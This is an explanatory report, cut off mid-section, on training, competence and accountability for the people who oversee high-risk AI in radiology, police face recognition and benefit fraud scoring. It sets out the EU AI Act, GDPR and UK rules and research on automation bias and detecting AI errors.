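# Training, certification and accountability of people who oversee high-risk AI in healthcare, policing and public administration

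## Who oversees high-risk AI, and what are they supposed to do?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means watching what an AI system does, noticing when it goes wrong and stepping in before the mistake harms someone. Hospitals, police forces and benefits agencies need it because the systems they use make errors that engineers have not managed to remove. The European Union's AI Act also requires human oversight for the systems it classes as high-risk. The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

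The people who do this work are often not AI specialists. They have another job, and the AI system has become part of it.

A radiologist opens a CT scan of a patient's head. Software has already analysed the images, outlined a region and estimated the probability that the patient is bleeding inside the skull. The radiologist decides whether the software is right, then writes and signs the report. If she misses a real bleed, the patient may reach a neurosurgeon too late, and if she accepts a false alarm, the patient may be treated unnecessarily. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case in detail.

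A police officer has a security camera still of a burglar. A face-recognition system has compared the face with a database of photographs and returned a possible match. The officer must decide whether the match justifies an arrest or only more inquiries.

A caseworker in a benefits agency opens a sickness benefit claim that a model has scored as a fraud risk. She can let the payments continue, ask for documents or stop the payments, and a family may depend on the money while she decides.

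### The basic terms

Under *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a provider is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses the system under its own authority. If a company sells scan software to a hospital, the company is the provider and the hospital is the deployer. A benefits agency that builds its own scoring model and runs it under its own name is both.

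The overseer is the person the deployer assigns to monitor the system or check its outputs, and who has the power to intervene. In all three situations, the overseer is also the user.

The Bundesnetzagentur, the German regulator, sets out two ways a system can become high-risk in *High-risk AI systems*. One is through product law, when the AI is a product, or part of one, that an outside body must assess before sale. The scan software falls into this group as a medical device. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high-risk systems under the AI Act* gives an algorithm that analyses scans to flag disease as a typical case. Taylor Wessing's law firm note *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* treats the classification as settled after the May 2026 political agreement on the amendments.

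The other route is a list of sensitive uses in the EU AI Act's *Annex III*. The list includes remote biometric identification, which means recognising people by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. It also includes systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits. The European Commission's published examples of high-risk systems include one that identifies a burglary suspect from a security-camera image. A device that checks a driver's fingerprint against the one stored on the driver's identity card does not count as remote biometric identification, since it only confirms who someone claims to be.

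In the benefits example, the system is high-risk even though a person makes the decision. The European Commission reasons that a flag determines which claims face scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal, so the model has shaped the outcome before the caseworker opens the file. By contrast, software that only summarises medical reports can fall outside the high-risk class if the case handler must consult the relevant information in the reports before deciding. Outside the EU, "high-risk AI" is a looser term for comparable systems.

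An override is an overseer's decision to set aside or replace an AI system's output. A radiologist, for example, overrides the software when she deletes its finding from the report. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the statutory phrase as "disregard, override or reverse" an output, and this report uses "override" for all three.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output when other available evidence shows it to be wrong. A police officer shows it by acting on a false match despite evidence showing that the suspect was in another city. If nobody could have told the false match from a true one, acting on it is a mistake but not automation bias.

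AI literacy is general knowledge of what AI systems do, where they fail and what harm they can cause. It is broader and shallower than the competence needed to oversee a particular system. A radiologist with AI literacy knows that scan-reading software may do worse on images from a scanner it was not trained on. To oversee the tool she uses, she also needs to know, for instance, whether it tends to misread calcifications, and to be able to recognise a calcification when it does.

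### Approving an output and monitoring a system

Oversight can mean two different jobs. An approver must agree before anything happens, while a monitor watches a system that runs by itself and may step in. The older terms for these roles are "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, compare the approver to a gate and the monitor to a switch. They distinguish the two by asking whether the process would still produce a decision without the person.

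They illustrate the break with an established scale of automation. At level 5, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At level 6, it goes ahead unless the human objects within a limited time. The two levels are adjacent, but if the human has stepped away, the computer acts only at level 6.

The same person may have to approve some actions in advance and be able only to stop or reverse others. A radiologist must sign a report before it goes out, but the software may move suspected bleeds to the top of her reading list without asking anyone, and she can at most override it. An arrest requires a police officer's decision. A caseworker's role depends on how the agency has arranged the work. If a flagged claim stays in payment until she decides otherwise, the agency cannot stop the money without her. If a high score suspends payment automatically and she can only restore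 it, the claimant goes unpaid until she acts.

Baum and Laux add a condition that many formal arrangements would fail. They do not count someone who must click "approve" on every case, and does so without judgement, as an overseer. Such oversight is nominal, meaning that the organisation has assigned and documented it but it has little or no effect on outcomes. On their account, real oversight always requires someone in the switch position, who does not run the process but has the preparation and the means to intervene in it. That is stricter than ordinary usage, and probably too strict for a hospital or an agency where the approver is often the only person who looks at the case. They have a good reason for it, though, which is that a person who runs a process becomes familiar with it and may lose the distance needed to judge it. Where one person has to both run and oversee a process, they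 recommend putting another overseer somewhere else in the organisation.

### Three layers of oversight

Gaube and colleagues develop that idea most fully. The group of twenty researchers, including Baum and Laux, spans computer science, psychology, law and neighbouring fields, and its framework came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. They define oversight as a deliberate activity that a person is assigned and trained to do, so a clinician who merely happens to be in the room does not count. They measure its effectiveness by whether harm becomes less likely and less severe.

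They then divide the work into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a person stops, changes or overrides individual outputs before they cause harm. In systemic oversight, people review many cases and change the system or the work around it, for example by retraining the model or restricting it to certain patients. In compliance oversight, people enforce legal and contractual duties and may order corrections or withdraw the system.

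| Layer | Marked scan | Face-recognition match | Risk-scored claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The reporting radiologist | The officer, or a specialist who compares faces | The caseworker |
| Systemic | Senior radiologists, heads of CT or other scan types, clinical safety teams, system designers | The police unit that runs the system, with the provider's engineers | Technical staff who compare scores across groups of claimants |
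| Compliance | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies | The force's legal and data-protection staff, outside regulators | The agency's compliance officers, outside regulators |

The radiology column follows Gaube and colleagues. The benefits column adapts their hiring example, in which a model scores job applicants from recorded interviews. They give no policing example, so the middle column is an extrapolation. A given police force may have nobody who fits the lower two rows.

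People at different layers of oversight can see different problems. A radiologist who rejects a false alarm protects that patient, but she can't tell from a single scan whether the tool does worse on some group of patients, or has started to since the last update. To find that out, someone has to review alert rates, clusters of overrides and incident reports every week or month. In the hiring example, the manager can notice that one recording is poor but, like a caseworker looking at a single claim, can't see patterns across cases. Only the technician, who watches scores by group, can notice that applicants whose first language is not English keep scoring lower.

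People at different layers of oversight also have to share information. If the radiologist corrects the report and tells nobody, the safety team has one fewer sign that the tool is failing. Adding overseers can also weaken oversight. In the hiring case, Gaube and colleagues found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the problem to the other.

The compliance layer is the least settled part of the scheme. In the general definition, its staff monitor the task in real time, but in the radiology example they rely on periodic audits and react to serious incidents, which sounds much more like what compliance officers do. The evidence behind the framework is also thin so far. The researchers filled in their own template for four uses, including air traffic control and automated insulin delivery, which shows that the template is usable but not that a hospital with three layers catches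 more errors than one with a single layer.

### Why able people find it hard

The classic account of this difficulty, Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), predates all of these systems. It discusses operators in process plants, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Bainbridge describes a designer who considers the human operator unreliable and automates as much as possible, but still leaves the operator the tasks that nobody could work out how to automate. These tend to be rare and difficult, and the operator no longer does the easy tasks that used to keep him in practice.

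Skills fade without use. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and has to correct. Bainbridge argued that after a long period of monitoring an automated process, the experienced operator may have become a novice again. Deskilling is this loss of unaided skill after a period of working with automation. It becomes apparent when the operator has to take over, because by then something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual.

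Knowledge also fades without use. People remember best what they use often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result. Bainbridge doubted that people would retain much from classroom teaching without practical exercises. She also suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

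She also held, citing vigilance research from 1950, that even a highly motivated person cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She thought it unwise to keep operators alert by making the computer fail more often, because they would stop trusting it.

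Bainbridge's most serious objection is that an organisation installs a computer because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is doing the job properly. She called this "an impossible task". If human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is unclear on what basis the operator should reject the computer's decision.

Her paper is a short argument that draws on other people's studies. The half-hour limit does not apply directly to a radiologist, who reads one scan after another and makes a decision on each, while a plant operator watches a steady dial. The argument about skill does apply, to the extent that the radiologist runs the software first and only checks what it has outlined. The caseworker may be worse off. If the model passes most claims and sends her the suspicious ones, she gradually loses her sense of what an ordinary claim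 looks like, which she needs to recognise a false alarm.

The "impossible task" also varies with what the overseer can check the output against. The radiologist has the same images as the software. The officer cannot repeat a search through a large database, but can compare the two faces and look for evidence unrelated to faces. The caseworker cannot check a fraud risk of 80 per cent against the file; she can only find out whether the claimant meets the conditions for the benefit. Each of them can do something useful, provided they make their own judgement instead of asking whether the computer's answer looks reasonable.

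Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impossible. But a deployer that buys a system to save staff time will not be eager to spend that time on practising without it.

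### Competence, conditions and accountability

Training might improve a caseworker's ability to tell a sound flag from a false one when she has the whole file and half an hour. But her oversight also depends on her working conditions. Her agency may allow her only five minutes, hide the reasons for the score and praise the staff who clear the most cases. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs among the pressures that undermine oversight, and training cannot remove those targets.

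Who is accountable for the result is a separate question. If the caseworker wrongly stops a family's benefits, responsibility might fall on her, her manager, the agency or the provider, and neither her skill nor her workload settles which. Gaube and colleagues warn against giving people responsibility without the means to prevent harm, which shifts blame from designers and organisations to the individual at the end of the process. The caseworker could be blamed in this way even if she fully deserves her certificate, because it shows what she can do in half an hour and her agency gives her five minutes.

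## What does the law require of the people who oversee AI?

The main EU rules are in Articles 4, 14 and 26 of the AI Act. Article 14 requires the provider to build a system that a person can oversee, and Article 26 requires the deployer to assign someone competent to oversee it. Article 4 concerns the AI literacy of everyone at either organisation who works with AI. None of these articles puts a duty on the overseer as such, though an overseer who is also the deployer, such as a radiologist who runs her own practice, has the deployer's duties.

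For now, only the literacy duty applies. The July 2026 amendment postponed the duties in Articles 14 and 26 until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the kind of system, but did not change their wording. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Future of Life Institute, 2026), which reproduces the amending text, lists no changes to either article.

### What the provider must make possible

Article 14 requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The aim is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider can build safeguards into the system, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the provider of scan software could make it always show the original image next to the marked one, and could instruct the hospital to have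 a radiologist read every scan before looking at the marks.

Article 14(4) lists what the system must enable an overseer to do. In the current text, as the European Commission publishes it, she must be able to:

- (a) understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor how it works, so that she can detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, especially where the system gives information or recommendations for a decision that a person takes;
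- (c) interpret the output correctly, taking into account the interpretation tools and methods available;
- (d) decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or override its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, with a stop button or something similar.

For the caseworker, point (a) might mean that the provider has to tell her that the model flags too many people with irregular working hours. Under point (c), she has to be able to find out whether a score of 80 means an 80 per cent probability of fraud or only that 80 per cent of claims score lower. Point (e) matters to her if the model suspends payments overnight without human approval, but hardly matters if it only sorts her inbox. The article allows for such differences because the list applies "as appropriate and proportionate".

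The provider must make all this possible but does not have to ensure that it happens. If, for example, the software has an override button but each override requires the caseworker to spend twenty minutes filling in forms, the provider could argue that it has satisfied point (d). An authority that disagreed would probably have to rely on the word "effectively" in Article 14(1), which no court has yet interpreted.

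Point (b) is the oddest item on the list, because a person can know about automation bias and still follow a wrong output. The journal article *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the provision on other grounds. It argues that the Act divides responsibility for the bias unevenly between providers and deployers, that the duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce, and that the focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The point about context is convincing. A provider can put a warning on the screen, and an inspector can check that it is there, but neither controls whether a hospital gives its radiologists forty more scans a day.

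For remote biometric identification, Article 14 also requires two competent people to verify each match separately before the deployer acts on it, though EU or national law can exempt the police.

The provider's duties under the Act may shrink for medical devices. The amendment lets the Commission limit several articles, including Article 14, where EU product law already gives equal or better protection. According to the text in the Official Journal of the European Union, the Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify the cases, and the limits must not lower the overall level of protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so the hospital's duty to assign a competent radiologist stays in the AI Act, though the design duty for scan software could move to medical-device law.

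### Whom the deployer must assign

The deployer's central duty, set out in Article 26(2), is to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*).

The Act lists competence separately from training, so a course certificate alone should not be enough; the person must also be able to do the work. Authority must at least include the power to override the system, and a caseworker who needs her manager's signature each time she departs from the score arguably lacks it. "Support" is the vaguest term but may prove the most useful, because it could cover time. A regulator could argue that an agency has not supported a trained caseworker if it allows her only five minutes a file. It is unclear whether that argument would succeed, since the Act does not define "support" and the duty does not apply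 yet.

The deployer largely decides how to meet this duty. Article 26(3) leaves it free to organise its own resources and activities when it implements the provider's oversight measures. But Article 26(1) also obliges it to follow the provider's instructions for use, so those instructions are a likely place to find a concrete training requirement. If they require a radiologist who has completed forty practice cases on the tool, for example, the hospital has to arrange those cases, whereas it can decide for itself what "a qualified professional" means if the instructions are no more specific than that. Strict conditions make a product harder to sell, but they also make it easier for the provider to blame the hospital if something goes wrong.

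Other parts of Article 26 come closer to what Gaube and colleagues call systemic oversight. The deployer must monitor the system and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend use. A hospital whose logs record overrides could work out how often its radiologists disagree with the software and on what kinds of scan, but Article 26 does not expressly require this.

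A deployer can also acquire the provider's duties. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), this can happen when an organisation puts its own name on a high-risk system, modifies one substantially, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. A police force that started using general image-matching software to identify suspects, for example, would have changed the software's purpose in this way. It would then have to meet Article 14 as well as Article 26, although it did not write the software and may not know where it fails.

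### AI literacy, before and after the amendment

Article 4 of the European Union's AI Act, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers all AI systems, not only high-risk ones. It originally required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among their staff and anyone else who operated AI systems for them. Since 27 July 2026, under the amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union, they have instead had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", but they do not have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

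The old duty also required only effort, "to their best extent", but that effort had to aim at a sufficient level of literacy. The new duty removes that target. The legislators explain why in the recitals, the explanatory notes at the start of the amending text. Stakeholders had reported that a stringent duty did not suit every type of organisation, and data indicated that it added to the compliance burden, particularly for smaller enterprises.

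The remaining duty is still binding, so organisations must do something. In choosing what to do, they must consider their staff's knowledge, experience, education and training, the setting, and the people on whom they will use the system. A benefits agency that does nothing is in breach, but putting all its staff through an hour's online course would probably be enough to comply, regardless of how much they remember a month later. The amendment also requires the Commission to publish practical examples of how to comply, and the European Artificial Intelligence Board, on which the member states sit, to adopt recommendations that include common objectives.

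Article 26(2) is much stricter, because the people a deployer assigns to oversight must have the necessary competence. A hospital cannot comply merely by supporting their development. Recital 91 of the original Act counts an adequate level of AI literacy as part of that competence, so Article 26(2) keeps something like the old standard for overseers. However, a recital is not binding by itself, and Article 26 does not yet apply. Until it does, the only training duty the Act places on the caseworker's agency is the one that legislators have just weakened.

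### When the duties start

The starting date depends on how the system became high-risk. These are the dates for the three running examples under the amended Act:

| System | High-risk duties start | If the same type and model was already on the market or in use |
|---|---|---|
| Scan software (medical device, Annex I) | 2 August 2028 | No duties unless the design changes significantly, but 2 August 2030 at the latest if it is intended for public authorities |
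| Police face recognition (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| Benefits risk score (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

The original dates were 2 August 2026 for Annex III and 2 August 2027 for Annex I, so the delay is sixteen months for the police force and the benefits agency, and a year for the hospital. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that the legislators chose fixed dates instead of waiting for technical standards, and advises companies not to plan on a further extension. That advice is prudent, although the original dates were also fixed and were still postponed.

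Under the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union, the exception for older systems covers a type and model of system, not the individual copy. If a provider lawfully sold one copy of a scan tool in 2027 and its design did not change significantly, private hospitals could go on buying the same model after August 2028 with no high-risk duties, so they would not need an Article 26 overseer. Providers update software often, so the reach of the exception will depend a good deal on whether retraining a model counts as a significant change in its design.

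Public authorities cannot rely on the exception beyond 2 August 2030. The 2024 Act set that date, and the amendment did not change it. A benefits agency with an old scoring model therefore gets an extension of two years and eight months after the ordinary start, down from four years. It is less clear whether the deadline covers public hospitals, because it applies only to systems intended for use by a "public authority", a term the Act does not define.

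### A person who cannot overturn the output

The benefits model stays high-risk even though a caseworker decides. The Commission's draft guidelines on classification make this a general rule for Annex III, stating that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk" (quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system*, 2026). Classification depends on the purpose the provider intends, and having a caseworker decide does not change that purpose. Her involvement may still matter when a provider claims one of the exemptions for systems with little influence on decisions, as Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026) notes.

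Whether the caseworker can overturn the score therefore makes no difference to classification. These guidelines do not cover whether she is an adequate overseer, because the European Commission limited them to classification and left compliance to later guidelines. The Act itself is fairly clear that a caseworker who cannot overturn the score lacks the authority that Article 26(2) requires. If the software gives her no way to override it, the provider has also failed to meet point (d) of Article 14(4).

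The guidelines are not final. The Commission presented them on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, reports no formal timetable for adoption. However, *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a guide by the vendor Secure Privacy, reports that the Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026. Even the final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

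### Decisions without a person: the data-protection rule

Article 22 of the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, gives people a separate right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A decision to stop a family's benefits meets this test. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, the law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. The AI Act leaves the GDPR intact, so an agency may have to comply with both laws.

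The AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, whereas under the GDPR, human involvement can exempt a decision from the rules, because Article 22 does not apply if a person takes the decision. The GDPR therefore gives an agency a reason to claim that a caseworker decided, even when she only approved the system's output. Europe's data protection authorities addressed this in guidelines revised in 2018, which require the involvement to be more than a token gesture and to come from someone with the authority and competence to change the decision. On that reading, Article 22 still applies if the caseworker cannot overturn the system's score.

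The Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores (C-634/21). A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When the applicant asked how the score was calculated, SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weights secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

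The Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to refusal. The judges were concerned that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant would have no right to an explanation from SCHUFA, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked.

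It is less clear how the judgment applies to the caseworker. If her agency stops payments almost every time the score is high, a claimant could argue that the score is the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. But the judgment concerns a private company that sends scores to a separate lender, and it refers to contracts. An agency that runs its own model has both the score and the explanation, so the gap that concerned the judges is smaller. The Court also did not say how much reliance is "strong". A high rate of agreement alone is weak evidence of strong reliance, since a careful caseworker would usually agree with an accurate model.

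The GDPR does not cover police work on crime, but Article 11 of Directive (EU) 2016/680 similarly restricts decisions there that rest solely on automated processing. Article 26(10) of the AI Act is more specific. When police search for a face in recorded images, as with the burglar in the security camera still, they may not rely solely on the system's output for any decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone. An arrest therefore needs something besides the match, though the word "solely" does not make clear how much more.

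### The UK test of meaningful involvement

The UK has no general AI statute and therefore no counterpart to Article 26(2). Its rule on human involvement is in data-protection law. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone who applies this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can make regulations on which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

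The Act added the word "meaningful" to the statute but relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions. Most significant decisions may now be fully automated, provided that the organisation tells people about them and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, including health data. A sickness benefit decision will often use health data, so the agency would still have a strong reason to show that a caseworker was meaningfully involved.

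The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, wrote its *Guidance on AI and data protection* for the old Article 22 and put it under review when the 2025 Act became law, but it is still helpful on what reviewers have to do. They should actively check the system's recommendation, weigh it against all the available information and other relevant factors, and have the authority and competence to go against it. Organisations should train reviewers and give them the support and incentives to override the system where necessary. The regulator also warns, as the AI Act does not, that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they have genuinely assessed its outputs.

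That comes closer than anything in Articles 14 or 26 to judging oversight by what the overseer does. But the organisation still decides what "routinely" means and what would show that an assessment was genuine.

### What the texts leave open

None of these laws lists what overseers must be taught, sets minimum training hours or requires an examination. Article 14(4) implies some of the content, such as the system's limitations and what its outputs mean, but a provider could cover those in a two-page leaflet or a two-week course. The laws also do not specify whether a radiologist must retrain when the provider releases a new version of the software, although the new version may fail on scans that the old one read correctly.

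There is no register of overseers either. Public authorities must register their use of many high-risk systems in an EU database, and Article 26(8) forbids them to use any such system they find is missing from it. A patient or claimant could therefore look up some of the systems, but not whether the person overseeing them is qualified.

The Act's largest omission is a measure of effective oversight. It requires systems that people can oversee effectively, but it specifies no detection rate (the share of wrong outputs that an overseer catches) or false-override rate (the share of correct outputs that an overseer wrongly sets aside). Two police forces could hold identical training records even if staff catch nine in ten false matches at one and one in ten at the other. Under Article 27, public bodies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most Annex III systems.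 They must describe their oversight measures in that assessment, but they do not have to report whether the measures work.

Some of the missing detail may come from technical standards. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only one of the standards that the Commission requested for high-risk systems had appeared, and it covers providers' quality management. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its own interpretation of Article 14 in its *Human oversight guideline*.

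The amendment also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Article 26, which will be more important for deployers. These could explain what "necessary" competence and support mean for a hospital or a benefits agency. The amendment sets a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on the overlap with product law, but none for those on Article 26.

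## What must an overseer know and be able to do?

The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but does not specify what they must be able to do. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) take the purpose of oversight to be reducing risk and argue that a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions.

### The four conditions

Causal power is the ability to change what happens. A caseworker has it if she can restore a suspended payment and the money reaches the family. She lacks it if she can only watch, or if she has what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or an objection that the agency ignores by default. An unattractive option still counts as a real one, so a caseworker who must spend twenty minutes on forms for each override has causal power, even if she rarely uses it.

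Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation. The overseer has to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong, what she can do about it and what effect that would have. Her knowledge doesn't have to be perfect. A radiologist can oversee scan software without knowing how it calculates a probability, as long as she can recognise when not to rely on it.

Self-control means that an overseer can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it through. She may lack it if she has not slept, or if her job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind would wander.

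An overseer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risk and gives proper weight to the other interests at stake. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides outputs that rank people of colour highly. Even if he met the other three conditions, his oversight could do more harm than having no overseer.

On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions. Competence makes these conditions easier to meet but is not itself one of them. A competent radiologist is more likely to know what she needs to know and to use her powers well, but her competence does not help if the software gives her no way to reject its finding.

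Sterz and colleagues also hold that a person is morally responsible for an outcome because she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An employer who withholds one of these therefore reduces the overseer's responsibility as well as her effectiveness. People seem to feel this reduction themselves. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt that they knew less and had contributed less to the crash than participants with one. The finding is about what participants felt, so it doesn't show whether they also noticed fewer problems.

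The list in Article 14(4) covers most of these requirements, but it includes little about fitting intentions, since the law regulates conduct more than motives. Sterz and colleagues also point out that the list refers to the system's output but not its input. That could matter to the police officer, who may need to check the original security camera image to see that it is too blurred to support any match.

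### What training can and cannot supply

Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder an overseer, from stop buttons to exhaustion. Training is the only one they link to all four conditions for effective oversight. They arrived at these links by reasoning, not measurement, and accept that some need empirical research. The links also don't show how much each factor helps. Training can teach a caseworker to use an override quickly, but only if the system has one.

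The table applies their factors to the radiologist, the officer and the caseworker.

| Condition | What training can supply | What the employer or provider must supply |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Practice with the override, so that using it takes seconds | An override that works, permission to use it and time to do so |
| Epistemic access | How to read a score; which errors the system tends to make | The original scan, photograph or file; the reasons for the output; reports of earlier errors |
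| Self-control | Recognising the signs of lapsing attention | Breaks, manageable caseloads and shifts that leave people rested |
| Fitting intentions | A clear idea of what the role is for | Targets that do not reward quick acceptance; no second role that conflicts with oversight |

Training can help most with epistemic access, but it still depends on others to provide the relevant information. Gaube and colleagues ask whether the overseer has that information, notices it and interprets it correctly. A course can improve noticing and interpreting, but it can't help a caseworker decide whether a late tax return matters if she sees only the score of 80 it produced.

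Employers can also unintentionally undermine an overseer's good intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must invite only the best job candidates and also watch for unfairness in the system that ranks them. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. A caseworker with a daily quota faces a similar conflict. Overseers who expect to explain their decisions may take more care, but if they have to file a report only when they override the system, they may let doubtful outputs stand.

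*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on design workshops and theories of work design, accepts that designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad intentions. It recommends making the work motivating and satisfying so that good intentions are more likely. That is plausible, but trainers usually have no say in how the job is designed.

### Knowledge of the field, the system and fairness

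An overseer needs to know her field. A radiologist has to be able to recognise a bleed, a police officer or a specialist has to be able to compare faces, and a caseworker has to know who qualifies for a benefit. Sterz and colleagues expect physicians with more expertise in a disease to be better at recognising a system's wrong diagnoses, which seems right, though incomplete.

An overseer also needs to know how her particular system fails, and long experience in the job may not teach her this. A radiologist learns over decades what diseases look like and what mistakes her colleagues make, but the software may fail for unrelated reasons, such as a new scanner. She learns slowly from using the tool. If it errs in 1 per cent of cases and she checks 20 outputs a day, she meets about one error in a five-day week, and she learns from it only if someone later tells her the right answer.

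Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice a system getting worse. They asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI system, and told them that it had reached 96 per cent accuracy in validation. The system was right in nine of the first ten cases, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. Afterwards, six participants mentioned without prompting that it had become less reliable. When the experimenters asked directly about changes, 18 said they had noticed.

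Experience made no difference to the results, but the study could easily have missed a real advantage of seniority. The group was small, with 18 final-year medical students and only 11 experienced physicians, and only about one in nine participants worked in cardiology. Still, the study does not support the assumption that a doctor who can hear a heart murmur will notice when the software starts to miss murmurs.

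The physicians also learned that the system's training recordings came from people aged 21 or under. Even an experienced cardiologist could not have worked that out from the heart sounds, but she would need to know it before using such a tool on a 70-year-old.

*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* cites earlier experiments in which lay people followed advice more readily when they thought it came from an algorithm. The effect was weaker among people with expertise in forecasting, so untrained overseers may defer more than experts do. This is compatible with the heart-sound results, since an expert may be readier to reject outputs in general without being better at choosing which to reject.

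An employer also cannot establish whether senior staff know the tool's weaknesses just by asking them. The survey *AI, Meet Human* (2024) reports that overseers have repeatedly been unable to judge how well they can assess a machine's performance.

Judging whether outcomes are unfair takes another kind of knowledge, because there may be no agreed right answer to compare the output with. A patient is either bleeding or not, even if the scan is hard to read, but Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, argue that detecting unfairness requires a choice of standard. *Automation bias in the AI Act* takes up their example of a hiring system that selects 30 per cent of female candidates and 40 per cent of male ones, so that the women's rate is three-quarters of the men's. If the provider has specified a minimum rate, the overseer can see that the system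 falls short of it, but she or her supervisor may still have to decide whether the result is unfair. It is also uncertain whether the provider's standard binds the deployer.

She also needs some statistics. With ten women and ten men, those rates mean that the system selected three women and four men, a difference of one person, which is too small to support much of a conclusion. The same gap across thousands of candidates would be hard to dismiss.

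Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) add in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* that no system can satisfy every definition of fairness at once. They suggest that people who oversee hiring or credit scoring may need training in ethical reasoning, while overseers of autonomous vehicles may need to stay vigilant for long periods. The caseworker's role is closer to overseeing hiring or credit scoring.

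Relying on a person to ensure fairness can also make decisions less fair. *AI, Meet Human* reports that overseers with stereotypes about vulnerable groups tend either to skip the fairness check or to confirm the stereotype. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which a risk score did not make people's decisions more accurate and in some conditions widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

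### Telling wrong outputs from correct ones

Langer, Baum and Schlicker treat error detection as a signal-detection task. Signal detection theory deals with judgements on imperfect evidence, such as whether one has seen a face before or whether a test result indicates disease (examples from the encyclopedia OECS). For an overseer, the signal is an error by the AI. She judges how likely an output is to be wrong and overrides it if that likelihood seems high enough.

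Two rates describe an overseer's results. The detection rate, H, is the share of wrong outputs she overrides, and the false-override rate, F, is the share of correct outputs she overrides. Both depend on how well she can tell wrong outputs from correct ones (her sensitivity) and how much evidence of an error she needs before she overrides (her response threshold).

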